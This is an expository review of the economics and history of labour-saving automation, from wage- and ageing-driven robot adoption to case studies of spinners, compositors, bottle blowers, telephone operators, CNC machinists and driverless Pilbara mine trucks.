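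Hémous and colleagues also studied Germany's Hartz reforms, which made labour cheaper. Between 2003 and 2005, the reforms cut long-term unemployment benefits, loosened the rules on temporary work and lowered social contributions for low-paid jobs. Foreign companies with a tenth of their market in Germany increased their automation patents by about 27% less between 2005 and 2010 than companies with no German market. The gap then narrowed, perhaps because the effect was temporary or because of the financial crisis.

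The direction of this effect supports the main result, but its size is hard to explain. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by about 12% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its market in Germany, customers' relative low-skill wages therefore fell by only about 1.2%, which should reduce automation patents by about 3% on the study's own estimates. Hémous and colleagues compare the 27% fall with a predicted fall of 31%, but that prediction applies to a company that sells only in Germany. Either the reforms discouraged automation in other ways, for example by making vacancies easier to fill, or something else affected these companies at the same time.

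Higher wages can affect invention for longer than they affect purchases of machines, because inventors build on each other's work. In a simulation, Hémous and colleagues cut the ratio of high-skill to low-skill pay by 10% everywhere from 1995 to 2009. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the increase came from this accumulation of knowledge. The simulation leaves out the new machines' effect on wages, which would probably have widened the pay gap again.

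### Ageing workforces and robots

Factories can also run short of workers because the population is ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that ageing is a major reason why some countries use so many robots. Production work often requires strength and dexterity, and people tend to leave it from their fifties onwards. As younger and middle-aged workers become scarcer relative to older ones, production labour becomes more expensive and firms have more reason to automate.

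One study compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. It measured ageing by the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. A country where this ratio was expected to rise by ten percentage points more than in another added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of three. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. Germany is ageing much faster than the United States, which explains about half of the gap in adoption between them.

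Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, before most countries had many robots, and found similar effects. They did this to rule out the possibility that robots had affected ageing, for example by reducing the number of jobs that attract young immigrants. Ageing was also associated with more imports of other automated machinery, such as automatic welding machines, but not of computers or manual machine tools. If ageing countries were simply keener on new technology, they would probably have imported more computers too.

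Ageing countries also invent more robots. A difference in ageing as large as the one between Germany and the United States raises robot patents by about 24% relative to other patents. The robots then spread to countries with younger workforces. Firms around the world installed about 381,000 robots in 2017, and more than 80% of them came from Germany and Japan.

The evidence from within the United States is less clear. Acemoglu and Restrepo lacked data on robots in each local area, so they checked whether it had a robot integrator, a company that installs and programs robots. A simple comparison of 722 areas shows only a weak link with ageing. When they predicted ageing from past birth rates, a ten-percentage-point rise in ageing increased the chance of having an integrator by about six points, from an average of 20%. Using birth rates should be better, because young people move to places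 with good jobs, but the evidence for a stronger link depends heavily on this method.

The study does not directly measure how much of the effect works through wages. Hémous and colleagues combined its results with its figures on American blue-collar pay and calculated that a 1% rise in blue-collar manufacturing pay relative to average pay leads to about 3.9% more robot adoption and 1.5% more robot patents. They describe these estimates as back-of-the-envelope, but the numbers are similar in size to the results for machinery patents.

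### Sudden changes in the supply of labour

Immigration policy can change the supply of labour much faster than birth rates can. At the end of 1964 the US government ended the Bracero programme, which had brought seasonal Mexican workers to American farms. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that farms that lost these workers adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise, but they found no clear rise in farm wages. Firms may therefore automate in response to a shortage before any change in pay is visible, so wage data alone may not show why they automated.

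Lewis had earlier studied the opposite case, American cities that received many low-skilled immigrants during the 1980s. Metalworking and equipment plants there adopted fewer automation technologies than similar plants elsewhere. Hémous and colleagues, citing Lewis, report that three extra high school dropouts for every hundred high school graduates reduced the number of technologies a plant adopted by about 0.23, from an average of 3.1. They also cite a German study by Alexander Danzer, Carsten Feuerbaum and Fabian Gaessler (2020), which used a policy that determined where immigrants settled. Areas that gained more workers produced fewer automation inventions.

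### Minimum wages

A minimum wage raises labour costs by law, so an increase is less likely to result from new machines. Hémous and colleagues repeated their patent analysis with minimum wages from 22 countries. A 1% increase was associated with roughly 2% more automation patents. The result was less certain when they used only foreign minimum wages. Those estimates ranged from 1.4% to 2.6%, and one was not statistically significant. One would expect a weaker effect, because most factory workers earn more than the minimum.

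Two other studies look at employers rather than inventors. Grace Lordan and David Neumark (2018) found that increases in American minimum wages displaced low-skilled workers from jobs that machines could do. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang (2021) found that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to adopt industrial robots. The Chinese study gives more direct evidence of automation. Lordan and Neumark observed jobs, not machines, and an automatable job may also disappear because the employer closes or moves the work elsewhere.

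These findings agree with the theoretical result that a wage floor leads firms to automate simple work they would otherwise have left to people. But they concern some of the lowest-paid jobs, so they show that low-paid jobs are also at risk when labour costs rise.

### Unions and job protection

A union can encourage automation by winning higher pay, as when British mill owners in the 1820s looked for machines to replace striking spinners. It can also discourage automation by blocking machines or claiming part of the savings. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and would reduce a plant's other costs by $130,000. If the union can bargain for $40,000 of the savings once the firm has installed the machine, the firm keeps $90,000 and loses $10,000 on the purchase.

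Countries with stronger unions and stricter job protection tend to have more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this while checking whether labour market institutions changed their results on ageing, and they presume that higher labour costs explain it. They did not isolate the institutions' own effect, and countries with strong unions differ from others in many ways, including the quality of their technical training. Automation may also weaken unions by moving employment out of the industries where they have most members, which would make any positive effect of unions on automation harder to detect.

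American union elections allow a cleaner comparison. If a union wins with 51% of the vote at one firm and loses with 49% at another, the two firms are probably similar in other ways. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* compares firms where the union narrowly won with firms where it narrowly lost. Three years after a union victory, firms filed 8.7% fewer patents, and the quality of their patents was 12.5% lower. They had cut spending on research, and some of their most innovative inventors had left.

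This result is evidence against the idea that unions generally spur firms to innovate. But it covers all patents, and a firm can automate by buying machines instead of inventing them. The elections are also a poor test of whether high wages cause automation because, as the economists Wang and Young point out, researchers have found little evidence that a union's election win raises wages substantially. If pay hardly changes, a firm gains no new reason to replace its workers, and something else must explain the fall in patents.

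Worker representation can also affect what happens after a firm decides to automate. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) combines records of individual German workers with data on robots at their plants. When a plant introduced robots, existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if the plant had a works council. A firm that has to keep people it no longer needs will save less from a robot at first, so works councils might slow adoption. But they might also make workers less inclined to resist robots, as at the German carmakers in the 1980s.

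### Whose wages matter?

Most of these studies classify people by education or age, so it is hard to tell how well their findings apply to well-paid semi-skilled jobs. A machine operator and a factory cleaner may both have left school without a diploma, but the operator's job takes longer to learn and pays more. The patent study uses manufacturing wages, so its low-skill group probably includes many semi-skilled production workers, but it cannot separate them from labourers.

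Hémous and colleagues also examined the wages of people with a middling level of education. When they left low-skill wages out of the analysis, a 1% rise in middle-skill wages was associated with 2.8% to 5% more automation patents. When they included both, the low-skill effect remained strong and the middle-skill effect became negative, though mostly not statistically significant. The wages of the two groups move so closely together that the researchers advise against reading much into this result, which at face value means that inventors respond to the cost of the least educated workers and not to the cost of those in the middle.

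Higher low-skill wages had a large effect on robot patents but no significant effect on patents for computer-controlled machine tools. These tools take over work from machinists, who usually train for more than a year, so the wages of people without a diploma may be a poor measure of the labour costs the tools save. The sample for machine tools was also much smaller, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

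Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of ageing comes closest to covering semi-skilled jobs, because it concerns production workers. It found that robot adoption responded more strongly to ageing in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers and had more tasks that robots could do. But its blue-collar group includes skilled machinists as well as semi-skilled operators. And if operators' pay rises because fewer people of the right age are available, the increase is not necessarily a rent, since other factories will pay it too.

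The studies mostly show that automation increases when a group of workers becomes more expensive or harder to find. This does not establish that firms single out jobs that are already well paid. To test that, researchers would need to compare jobs that take equally long to learn and are equally easy to automate but pay differently, for instance because only some of the plants have a generous union contract.

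## What happened to mule spinners, compositors, bottle blowers and telephone operators?

Histories of single trades can show what employers wanted from a machine and what happened to the people who had done the work. English mule spinners, American compositors (who set type for printing) and American bottle blowers were well paid when machines for their work arrived. American telephone operators earned only middling pay for young women, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, automated their work too.

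Contemporaries called the spinners, compositors and blowers skilled, not semi-skilled. Compositors served a four-year apprenticeship and blowers a five-year one, but these trades are still relevant here because much of the work took less time to learn. *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (Barnett, 1926), a study of machines in three unionised American trades, reports that after one year an apprentice blower made about as many bottles as a fully trained man. Apprentice compositors also soon became profitable to their employers at setting plain columns of text, the part of the trade that machines later took over. Some of the high pay in these trades may therefore have been a rent from limits on entry, although an apprentice who could make one kind of bottle quickly could not necessarily make them all.

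### Mule spinners and the self-acting mule

A mule spun cotton on hundreds of spindles at once. Its carriage rolled outwards to stretch and twist the yarn, then back as the yarn wound onto the spindles. By the 1820s steam or water power usually drove the outward run, but the spinner still pushed the carriage back and guided the winding by hand. Spinners hired and paid their own assistants, called piecers, who joined broken threads and were often children. Spinners earned more than a pound a week and were among the best-paid workers in a cotton mill.

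Britain legalised trade unions in 1824, and a wave of strikes followed. Andrew Ure, a chemist who defended the factory system in an 1835 book, wrote that mill owners near Manchester responded to a strike by asking Richard Roberts, a partner in an engineering firm, to design a mule that would do the spinner's part of the work itself. Roberts patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. Ure wrote that the workers called it the Iron Man, and he offered it as proof that employers could use science to make unruly workers obedient. He wanted to persuade workers that strikes would cost them their jobs, so he had a reason to simplify the story.

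Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, also trace the machine to a strike. They find that spinners' wages had not risen beforehand, so a rise in pay cannot explain the timing. But spinners' pay was already high, and a strike cost the owner of an expensive mill money every day it stood idle. The owners may have wanted control over the work, as Braverman would argue, but mainly for the money.

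To find out whether the case was typical, Aurich and Dittmar counted reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1850 and compared them with patents in the same industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2% more patents across all industries and 2.3% more in textiles. After unions became legal, each report in textiles was associated with a further 7.6% rise. These links hardly changed when they controlled for wages and output in each industry, so a boom that produced both strikes and inventions is unlikely to explain them. Patents also did not rise before the strikes did.

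The legal change is useful evidence because Parliament did not intend it to encourage strikes. Its supporters expected unions to become less active once they were legal. However, newspaper reports are a rough measure of conflict, and a patent does not show that any mill used the invention. Strikes were associated with more patents of above-average quality, but not with more patents in the top 5% for quality.

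The work that inventors targeted is harder to fit into Ure's story. After 1824 textile patents shifted towards tasks done by workers who had not been in unions, and pay in the lower-paid jobs rose relative to the rest. Aurich and Dittmar conclude that the new technology increased the demand for less skilled and less organised workers. Roberts had tried to automate the tasks of a strong union's members, but employers could also reduce their dependence on such a union by adopting technology that used other workers.

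The self-acting mule spread slowly because early versions were costly and did not suit fine yarn, so hand mules stayed in use for decades. Nobody knows precisely how many spinners lost their jobs. The effect on pay is clearer. Tending a self-acting mule paid less than working a hand mule, and Aurich and Dittmar report that pay on the hand mules fell as well.

Ure had written that better machinery aimed to cut labour costs "by substituting the industry of women and children for that of men". In Lancashire this mostly did not happen. Men kept the job of minding the new mules, and by the end of the century they had one of the strongest unions in Britain. The economic historian William Lazonick argued in 1979 that employers kept them because they recruited and supervised the child piecers and made them work hard. A mill owner who replaced the men would have needed another way to manage the children.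 The historian Mary Freifeld later disagreed, arguing that the self-acting mule still needed skilled adjustment and that few women had had the chance to learn it. On either account, the machine did only part of the spinner's job.

### Compositors and the Linotype

In 1887 compositors still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, by picking metal letters out of a case one at a time. Newspapers paid them by the em, a unit of typeset matter. In the ten largest American cities, the average union rate for day work in 1891 was about 40 cents per thousand ems. A compositor set about a thousand ems an hour and worked about ten hours a day, earning roughly $4.

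Newspaper publishers wanted to cut the cost of setting type. Many already filled space with bought-in, ready-made columns, called "plate matter", because setting their own was so expensive. They also needed a great deal of type set in the last few hours before printing, when late news arrived.

The Linotype was a keyboard machine that cast type in whole lines. One operator could set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour. Manufacturers had built 8,618 of the machines by the end of 1903, and about 7,500 were in use in the United States and Canada.

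| Step in the estimate | Hand compositors |
|---|---|
| 7,500 machines, each doing the work of four compositors | 30,000 |
| Add half, because many machines ran for two or three shifts | 45,000 |
| Subtract a fifth, because operators worked eight hours and not ten | 36,000 |

Barnett called the result the potential displacement. It overstates how many people lost their jobs, partly because the machines needed operators. With one and a half operators per machine, about 11,000 people were doing the work of 36,000. It also overstates the losses because much of that work would not have existed at the old price.

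By 1895, 15 New York offices had installed 293 Linotypes and cut their regular printers from 1,512 to 968, a fall of 36%. They initially lost fewer than two jobs per machine, whereas Barnett's method would predict at least four. Former compositors were running the machines and had not yet reached full speed, and the papers were setting more type than before. Editors stopped buying plate matter and became more willing to discard columns that had already been set.

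The worst years for compositors were 1894 to 1896, when typesetting machines spread quickly during an economic depression. After 1897, rising demand more than made up for the labour that the machines saved. Publishers competed by adding pages, which created more typesetting work. If they had instead cut the price and sold more copies of the same paper, the extra work would have gone to press operators. Older compositors who could not work the keyboard fast enough gained little from the recovery. Some moved to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left the trade.

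Those who stayed were still well paid. Barnett found that machine operators in 1904 earned about 20% more per hour than hand compositors had in 1891, so they made about as much in eight hours as the compositors had in ten. Many operators earned more than the union rate. Their work was also steadier, though they found it more exhausting.

The International Typographical Union accepted typesetting machines but, from 1889, required that trained printers operate them. Local unions agreed to reduced pay for members who were still learning, and some bought or rented machines for members to practise on. The union also kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, so that displaced men would have the first chance at the new jobs.

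Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength for the outcome, and one of the Federation's organisers thought typists would otherwise have run the machines. Barnett doubted this. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up, and firms without a union also hired printers. An operator needed to know almost everything a compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the case.

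This knowledge was worth paying for because the machine was expensive. Suppose a Linotype costs $4 a day in interest, rent and power, and runs for eight hours. A printer who earns $4 a day and sets 5,000 ems an hour costs the firm 20 cents per thousand ems, including the machine. A typist who earns $2 a day and sets 3,000 ems an hour costs 25 cents. The typist's wage is half as high, but the typist sets too little type to make up for the cost of the machine.

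The Linotype fits the claim that employers automate expensive labour to save money, but the claim that automation shrinks the occupation holds for compositors only during a few years in the 1890s.

### Bottle blowers and the Owens machine

Bottle blowers worked in groups of three men and four boys. Two of the men blew glass into iron moulds and the third shaped the necks, while the boys opened the moulds, carried bottles and cleaned the pipes. Barnett estimates that blowers earned about $7 a day in 1905, three to four times as much as an unskilled labourer.

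Machines entered the trade in stages. From 1898, semi-automatic machines spread for making jars and other wide-mouthed containers, though they still needed a worker to gather the molten glass. By 1905, 250 of these machines were doing the work of about 1,500 blowers. Almost nobody left the trade as a result, because demand for other kinds of bottles was growing fast. The blowers' union also won control of the jobs on these machines after a long fight with a rival glass workers' union.

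Michael Owens, who had been a bottle blower himself, then invented a machine that sucked the glass out of the furnace and needed no skilled worker. In 1906 his company put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents by machine and $1.47 by hand. The machine's bottles were also more uniform in weight and capacity, which was becoming more valuable because laws on measures were getting stricter and more bottlers were using filling machines. Firms therefore had both of the motives in the standard argument, cost and quality.

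The number of Owens machines rose from eight in 1905–06 to 200 in 1916–17. By then one machine could make as many bottles as 54 hand blowers. The table gives Barnett's estimates for the industry, some of them approximate.

| | 1905 | 1917 | 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles and jars made (million gross) | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Hand blowers | 9,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Operators of semi-automatic machines | 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 |

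Bottle output doubled between 1905 and 1917, but the number of skilled jobs fell by 60%. Most of the losses came in two bursts, after 1907 and after 1913, as Owens's company adapted the machine to new kinds of bottle. Prohibition, which took effect in 1920, accounts for some of the later decline. So do other automatic machines, which fed glass into the moulds without suction and largely replaced the semi-automatic ones from 1917.

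The machines could have spread faster, but Owens's company licensed them only to selected manufacturers, each for particular kinds of bottle. Small orders also stayed with hand blowers for a time, because a machine built for long runs was poorly suited to making a few bottles of a special shape.

To limit the damage, the union pressed for three shifts a day to share out the work, reduced the number of apprentices and encouraged semi-automatic machines, which still employed its members. In 1909 it also agreed to cut piece rates by 20% on the heavier beer and soda bottles, and in 1912 it accepted a further 20% cut in the rates for everything the Owens machine could make.

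Employers had asked for a 50% wage cut in 1909, and their reasoning resembles Allen's account of the power loom. They argued that when hand workers are expensive, even a crude experimental machine makes a profit, so its owners can keep improving it. Lower wages would make such machines unprofitable at the start, and firms would abandon them. The union's leaders replied that wage cuts had never stopped anyone from inventing a machine.

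Barnett found that the pay cuts had no appreciable effect on the number of jobs lost, which is plausible given the gap in costs. He put the two cuts together at 38%. If all the labour in a gross of beer bottles had become 38% cheaper, it would still have cost 91 cents, compared with 10 cents by machine. The Owens machine had other costs, which its users did not disclose, but they would have had to be very large to close that gap. Economists who study rents ask why workers do not accept less pay to keep their jobs, but the blowers did accept less, and the cuts were far too small to save their jobs.

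By 1917 the average bottle blower earned about $6 a day, down from $7, while union wage rates overall had risen by 27% since 1907. Blowers' pay had fallen by about a third relative to that of other union members. At least half of the men who blew bottles by hand in 1907 had moved to unskilled work. Few wanted the job of watching an Owens machine, which paid 20 cents an hour in 1906, and there were not many such jobs.

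### Telephone operators and the dial

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T wanted young women with good eyesight and hearing, a pleasant voice and quick hands, preferably high school graduates. Operators learned the work in weeks rather than years, so this is the only one of the four occupations that was plainly semi-skilled. The pay was better than in many factory jobs and similar to a typist's, but not high for the economy as a whole. The work was tiring, and up to 40% of operators left each year.

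Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, conclude that AT&T automated mainly because its network was growing, not because of labour market conditions. Doubling an exchange from 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers raises the number of possible pairs of callers from about 50 million to about 200 million. Calls in large cities had to pass through more operators, so the number of operators grew faster than the number of telephones. By the early 1920s, operators made up around half of the company's workforce.

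The pattern of adoption supports this explanation. A city's population was by far the best predictor of whether it had a dial exchange by 1940. Cities where operators had formed a union were also somewhat more likely to have one, but population explained nearly ten times as much. AT&T was trying to save on labour, but the saving was large because of the amount of labour involved, not the pay of each worker.

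Automating the work of telephone operators took decades. Inventors had developed automatic switching in the late nineteenth century, but AT&T began recommending it for large cities only in 1917, and the last Bell exchange switched over in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021) attributes much of the delay to how AT&T had built its other activities around its operators. The company had to issue new telephones, numbers and directories before customers could dial for themselves. Until the equipment improved, it also paid for itself only in larger markets.

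When a small or medium-sized city did switch, the change usually took a few minutes. The number of young women working there as operators then fell by 50% to 80%. The operators who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and tended to be older and more experienced.

Nationally, however, there were more operators in 1940 than in 1920, although 60% of Bell telephones had dials by then. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Hotels, hospitals and other employers with their own switchboards employed another 6,000 in 1920 and 41,000 in 1940.

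To see what happened to the women who held these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, including those who changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that did not, and also with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later:

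- women in the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, which is about a third below the usual rate of staying in the job
- those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all
- those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

The last result uses each occupation's typical pay, because the census did not record individual pay until 1940. It therefore misses pay losses among workers who stayed in the same occupation, which modern studies of displaced workers can measure much better.

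Younger women who had not yet started work did better. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that switched before 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points, and the share in restaurants by 0.8. The employment rate for all women in this age group hardly changed.

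That last estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points in either direction, and the lost operator jobs had employed only about 0.7% of all young women. The data therefore do not firmly rule out a fall in employment as large as the original loss. Wages in other jobs show no clear decline either, but a change of 10% could have gone undetected.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs arose because employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have become operators. Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain them, because telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling. Most of the additional typists and secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. But in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch to dialling.

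### What decides how much skill is lost

Barnett, writing about the American trades, defined displacement of skill as the loss of the chance to sell a skill at the price it would have fetched without the machine. A bottle blower who went from $7 a day to a labourer's $2 had lost $5 a day, even if he was never out of work. The measure counts all pay above the unskilled rate, so it includes any rent as well as the reward for ability and training.

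He identified five factors that determine the size of the loss. The table applies them to the four occupations. The entries for spinners and telephone operators go beyond his own cases.

| Factor | Mule spinners | Compositors | Bottle blowers (Owens machine) | Telephone operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the machine spread | Over decades | About ten years | About twelve years, in stages | At once in most cities, over 60 years nationally |
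| How easily workers moved within the trade | Many became minders | Hard for older men | Hard, as blowers specialised and factories were scattered | Few found other telephone work |
| How far lower prices raised demand | Unclear, though cotton output grew | A great deal after 1897 | Very little | Not at all, as charges rose |
| How much labour the machine saved | Unclear | One operator did the work of four | One machine did the work of 54 | Up to 80% of operators in large cities, by AT&T's forecast |
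| How useful the old skill remained | Useful | Almost all of it useful | Useless | Useful for the calls that remained |

Slow adoption gives people time to retire or move, but it reduces the total loss only if fewer newcomers learn the trade in the meantime. Employers of bottle blowers kept taking apprentices in most years before 1913, because an apprentice cost half as much as a trained man and soon made almost as many bottles. Barnett thought that reforming apprenticeship earlier would have kept a thousand or more men out of a dying trade.

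He also doubted the view of many nineteenth-century economists that lower prices would usually save jobs. Suppose that a product sells for $1, of which 40 cents is labour. A machine cuts the labour to 10 cents but adds 10 cents per unit in machine costs, so the price falls to 80 cents. Each unit now needs a quarter of the labour, so sales would have to quadruple to keep everyone employed. A 20% price cut will rarely raise sales that much. If customers spent the same total amount as before, sales would rise by only 25%, and more than two thirds of the jobs would go.

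Whether displaced workers get jobs running the new machines depends partly on how much more they earned than labourers. In 1905 a blower earned so much more than a labourer that no firm would have paid him his usual wage to watch an Owens machine. By 1917 the gap had narrowed, and labourers earned about half as much as blowers. When the newer automatic machines arrived, many firms were willing to pay a little extra for experience in glassmaking, and about a third of the men who had operated semi-automatic machines found work on the new ones. High pay can therefore make a machine more attractive to an employer and also make the existing workers too expensive to keep on once it is running.

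A union's response can also matter, within limits. American stonecutters, the third trade that Barnett studied, fought the mechanical stone planer, and in Chicago they stopped its use for about a year from June 1899. Even so, planers and other new tools had pushed about half of the country's stonecutters out of the trade by 1915. The union's hostility was one reason so few of its members got jobs running the planers. The printers' union welcomed the Linotype and did far better, but the machine also required its members' knowledge, and the market for printed matter was growing.

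### The danger of choosing cases that fit

These stories are not a random sample. Barnett was studying how unions dealt with machines, so he looked at trades with strong unions, which tended to be well paid. The self-acting mule is famous because a strike led to its invention. Historians were less likely to write about machines that replaced poorly paid workers without a fight, or about well-paid trades that no machine ever entered.

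Three examples of well-paid trades that lost work to machines cannot show that high pay made automation more likely. Testing that would require listing both the well-paid and badly paid occupations that existed at some date, then seeing which were automated over the following decades.

The Owens bottle machine eliminated low-paid jobs in about the same proportion as well-paid ones. In 1905 the industry employed at least 8,000 unskilled helpers, most of them boys, alongside its 10,000 skilled workers. By 1924 automatic machines had made nine tenths of the helpers unnecessary. The boys had no union to keep a record of them, so a history that follows only the well-paid workers can easily mislead.

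## What happened to machinists, mine truck drivers and dockworkers?

Since the 1950s, machines have taken over much of the work of machinists, mine haul-truck drivers and, at a few ports, dockworkers. There is more evidence about these jobs than about the nineteenth-century trades, but much of it comes from companies and unions with a stake in the outcome.

### How numerical control works

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a drill, cuts or bends metal into parts. Before numerical control, a machinist read an engineering drawing and turned wheels and pulled levers to guide the tool. Numerical control stores the tool's movements as coded instructions. A programmer works out its path from the drawing, and motors move the tool along it. Someone still has to load the metal and watch for problems.

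Machining is on the border between semi-skilled and skilled work. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) calls the people who guided the older tools "semi-skilled" in some passages and "skilled" in others.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first numerically controlled tool for the US Air Force in the early 1950s because the Air Force wanted helicopter rotor parts more precise than even skilled machinists could readily make. The early tools were so expensive that few firms outside the aircraft industry bought them. Aircraft makers could afford them because many of their government contracts reimbursed their costs and added a profit.

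In the late 1960s Japanese firms developed cheaper, less precise numerically controlled machine tools for ordinary factories, partly by leaving out the sensors that checked the tool's position. Microprocessors made the controls cheaper and more flexible from the mid-1970s, and the technology became known as computer numerical control (CNC). CNC models made up 25% of Japan's lathe exports in 1975 and 95% in 1985.

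### Did managers choose it for control?

In 1946–47 General Electric developed record-playback, another way to automate machine tools. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The machinist still decided how to cut the part, whereas under numerical control a programmer in an office could decide.

In an essay reposted in 2019, the historian David Noble argued that the people who choose a technology shape it to suit their own ideology and power. He said managers preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from the shop floor, much as Braverman's theory would predict. Public money also helped numerical control prevail over alternatives. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to lecture notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*. Nicholas Carr adds in Rough Type's *The politics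 of programming* that General Electric and Westinghouse rushed to adopt the technology without giving simpler alternatives a chance.

Numerical control also had a technical advantage over record-playback. A recording is only as precise as the movements of the person who made it, so record-playback could not easily have produced the rotor parts the Air Force wanted.

Critics also doubted that the new tools generally took skill away from workers. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, and the journalist James Fallows discussed Noble's book in letters to the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner accepted that aerospace plants had separated programming from cutting metal. But he said such plants had under 10% of the installed tools and argued that numerical control was mainly used in small workshops, where it could add to a worker's skill. Fallows praised Noble's history but was not persuaded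 that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

Boustan and colleagues cite plant studies with differing findings about skill. A 1991 study found that machine shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. A 2007 study found that plants with CNC tools sought operators with more skill.

The early aircraft plants chose control even though it was more expensive, but the government was covering much of the cost. Their choice therefore does not show that they would have spent their own money on control, which is the evidence Braverman's argument needs.

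### What CNC did to metalworking jobs

Some tools were easier to computerise than others, with lathes switching early and grinding machines late. Boustan and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of CNC. For each of seven American metalworking industries, they combined the mix of tools in 1958 with the share of each type that was computerised in exports from Japan, Germany and Italy.

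Suppose lathes made up 60% of an industry's tools by value and grinding machines 40%. If half of the lathes and a tenth of the grinding machines exported so far were computerised, the industry's predicted CNC share would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Using foreign exports reduces the risk that the measure reflects American firms' own reasons for automating. In the years when the researchers could check, the predictions were strongly correlated with the tools that industries actually had.

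The table shows what happened when an industry's predicted CNC share rose by ten percentage points, roughly the gap between aircraft and car makers in 1990.

| Outcome in the industry, 1968–2007 | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Output (value added) per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| Workers with no more than a high school diploma | −14% to −21% |
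| Workers with a college degree | +19% |

The fall in production jobs and the rise in productivity held up in every check. The growth in graduate jobs disappeared when the researchers left out makers of precision mechanisms. The data cover only seven industries, so one unusual industry can make a big difference to the results.

Boustan and colleagues also compared 722 local areas between 1970 and 2000. In areas where the predicted CNC share of local employment rose three percentage points more than elsewhere, the share of people working in metal manufacturing fell 3.2 points more. But total manufacturing employment fell only about 0.35 points more, and overall employment did not fall. Other factories employed more people, and shops and wholesalers employed more men. These figures describe areas, not individuals, so a machinist may have lost a job while a neighbour gained one in a plastics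 factory.

Some metalworkers went back to school. Among men without a degree, a 10-percentage-point rise in their industry's predicted CNC share increased college enrolment by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 5%. Most of the increase was in full-time study for four-year degrees, so some of these men were probably leaving the trade.

Union members, who made up about 45% of metalworkers in the early 1970s, largely escaped the job losses. A ten-percentage-point rise in the predicted CNC share cut non-union employment by about 15% and had no measurable effect on union employment. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unionized firms bought the tools and kept their workers, though unions may instead have slowed adoption. When General Motors re-equipped its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in the 1980s, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees rather than opposing the new machines.

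### Driverless trucks in the Pilbara

In the Pilbara, in northern Western Australia, drivers haul iron ore out of huge open pits in trucks that can cost more than US$5 million each. An advert titled *Experienced Dump Truck Operator* offered A$54 to A$57 an hour on a roster of two weeks on and one week off, and required a year's experience in an open-pit mine. Similar jobs on the jobs site CareerOne paid about A$99,000 to A$109,000 a year. Researchers usually class truck driving as semi-skilled, although most semi-skilled jobs require less than a year's experience.

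Many of the drivers live in or near Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and fly in for each stretch of work. The head of a company that serves these workers, quoted in the trade magazine MINE, calls the work unpredictable and dangerous and says depression sets in when people return to their rooms. In 2009 the fatality rate in Australian mining was more than twice the national average, according to *Autonomous and remote operation technologies in Australian mining* (McNab and Garcia-Vasquez, 2011). Vehicle incidents caused about a third of the deaths.

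A driverless mine truck follows a GPS course that engineers have set in advance. A central system tracks the position, speed and direction of every other vehicle, and controllers watch the fleet from consoles, some of them in Perth. Mines suit the technology because the routes repeat and the company controls who uses the roads. Drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable than haulage, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*.

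Mining companies gave several reasons for automating, including productivity, safety and a shortage of workers. Bellamy and Pravica (2011), in *Assessing the impact of driverless haul trucks in Australian surface mining*, stress the rising cost of labour. A truck that runs day and night needs three drivers if they work 12-hour shifts and have one week off in three, before allowing for leave and sickness. A Caterpillar manager quoted in *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* put the total at about 4.5 people per truck with a driver and under 0.8 per driverless truck. At A$104,000 a year each, employing 3.7 fewer people saves about A$385,000 a year in wages per truck, as well as the cost of flights and accommodation.

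The companies report other large gains. The table gives figures from Rio Tinto, Fortescue (2020) and BHP (2019).

| Company | Reported result of driverless haulage |
|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | About 700 more running hours per truck in 2017 and about 15% lower unit costs for loading and hauling |
| Rio Tinto | No injuries attributed to the trucks between 2008 and early 2018 |
| Fortescue | 30% higher productivity |
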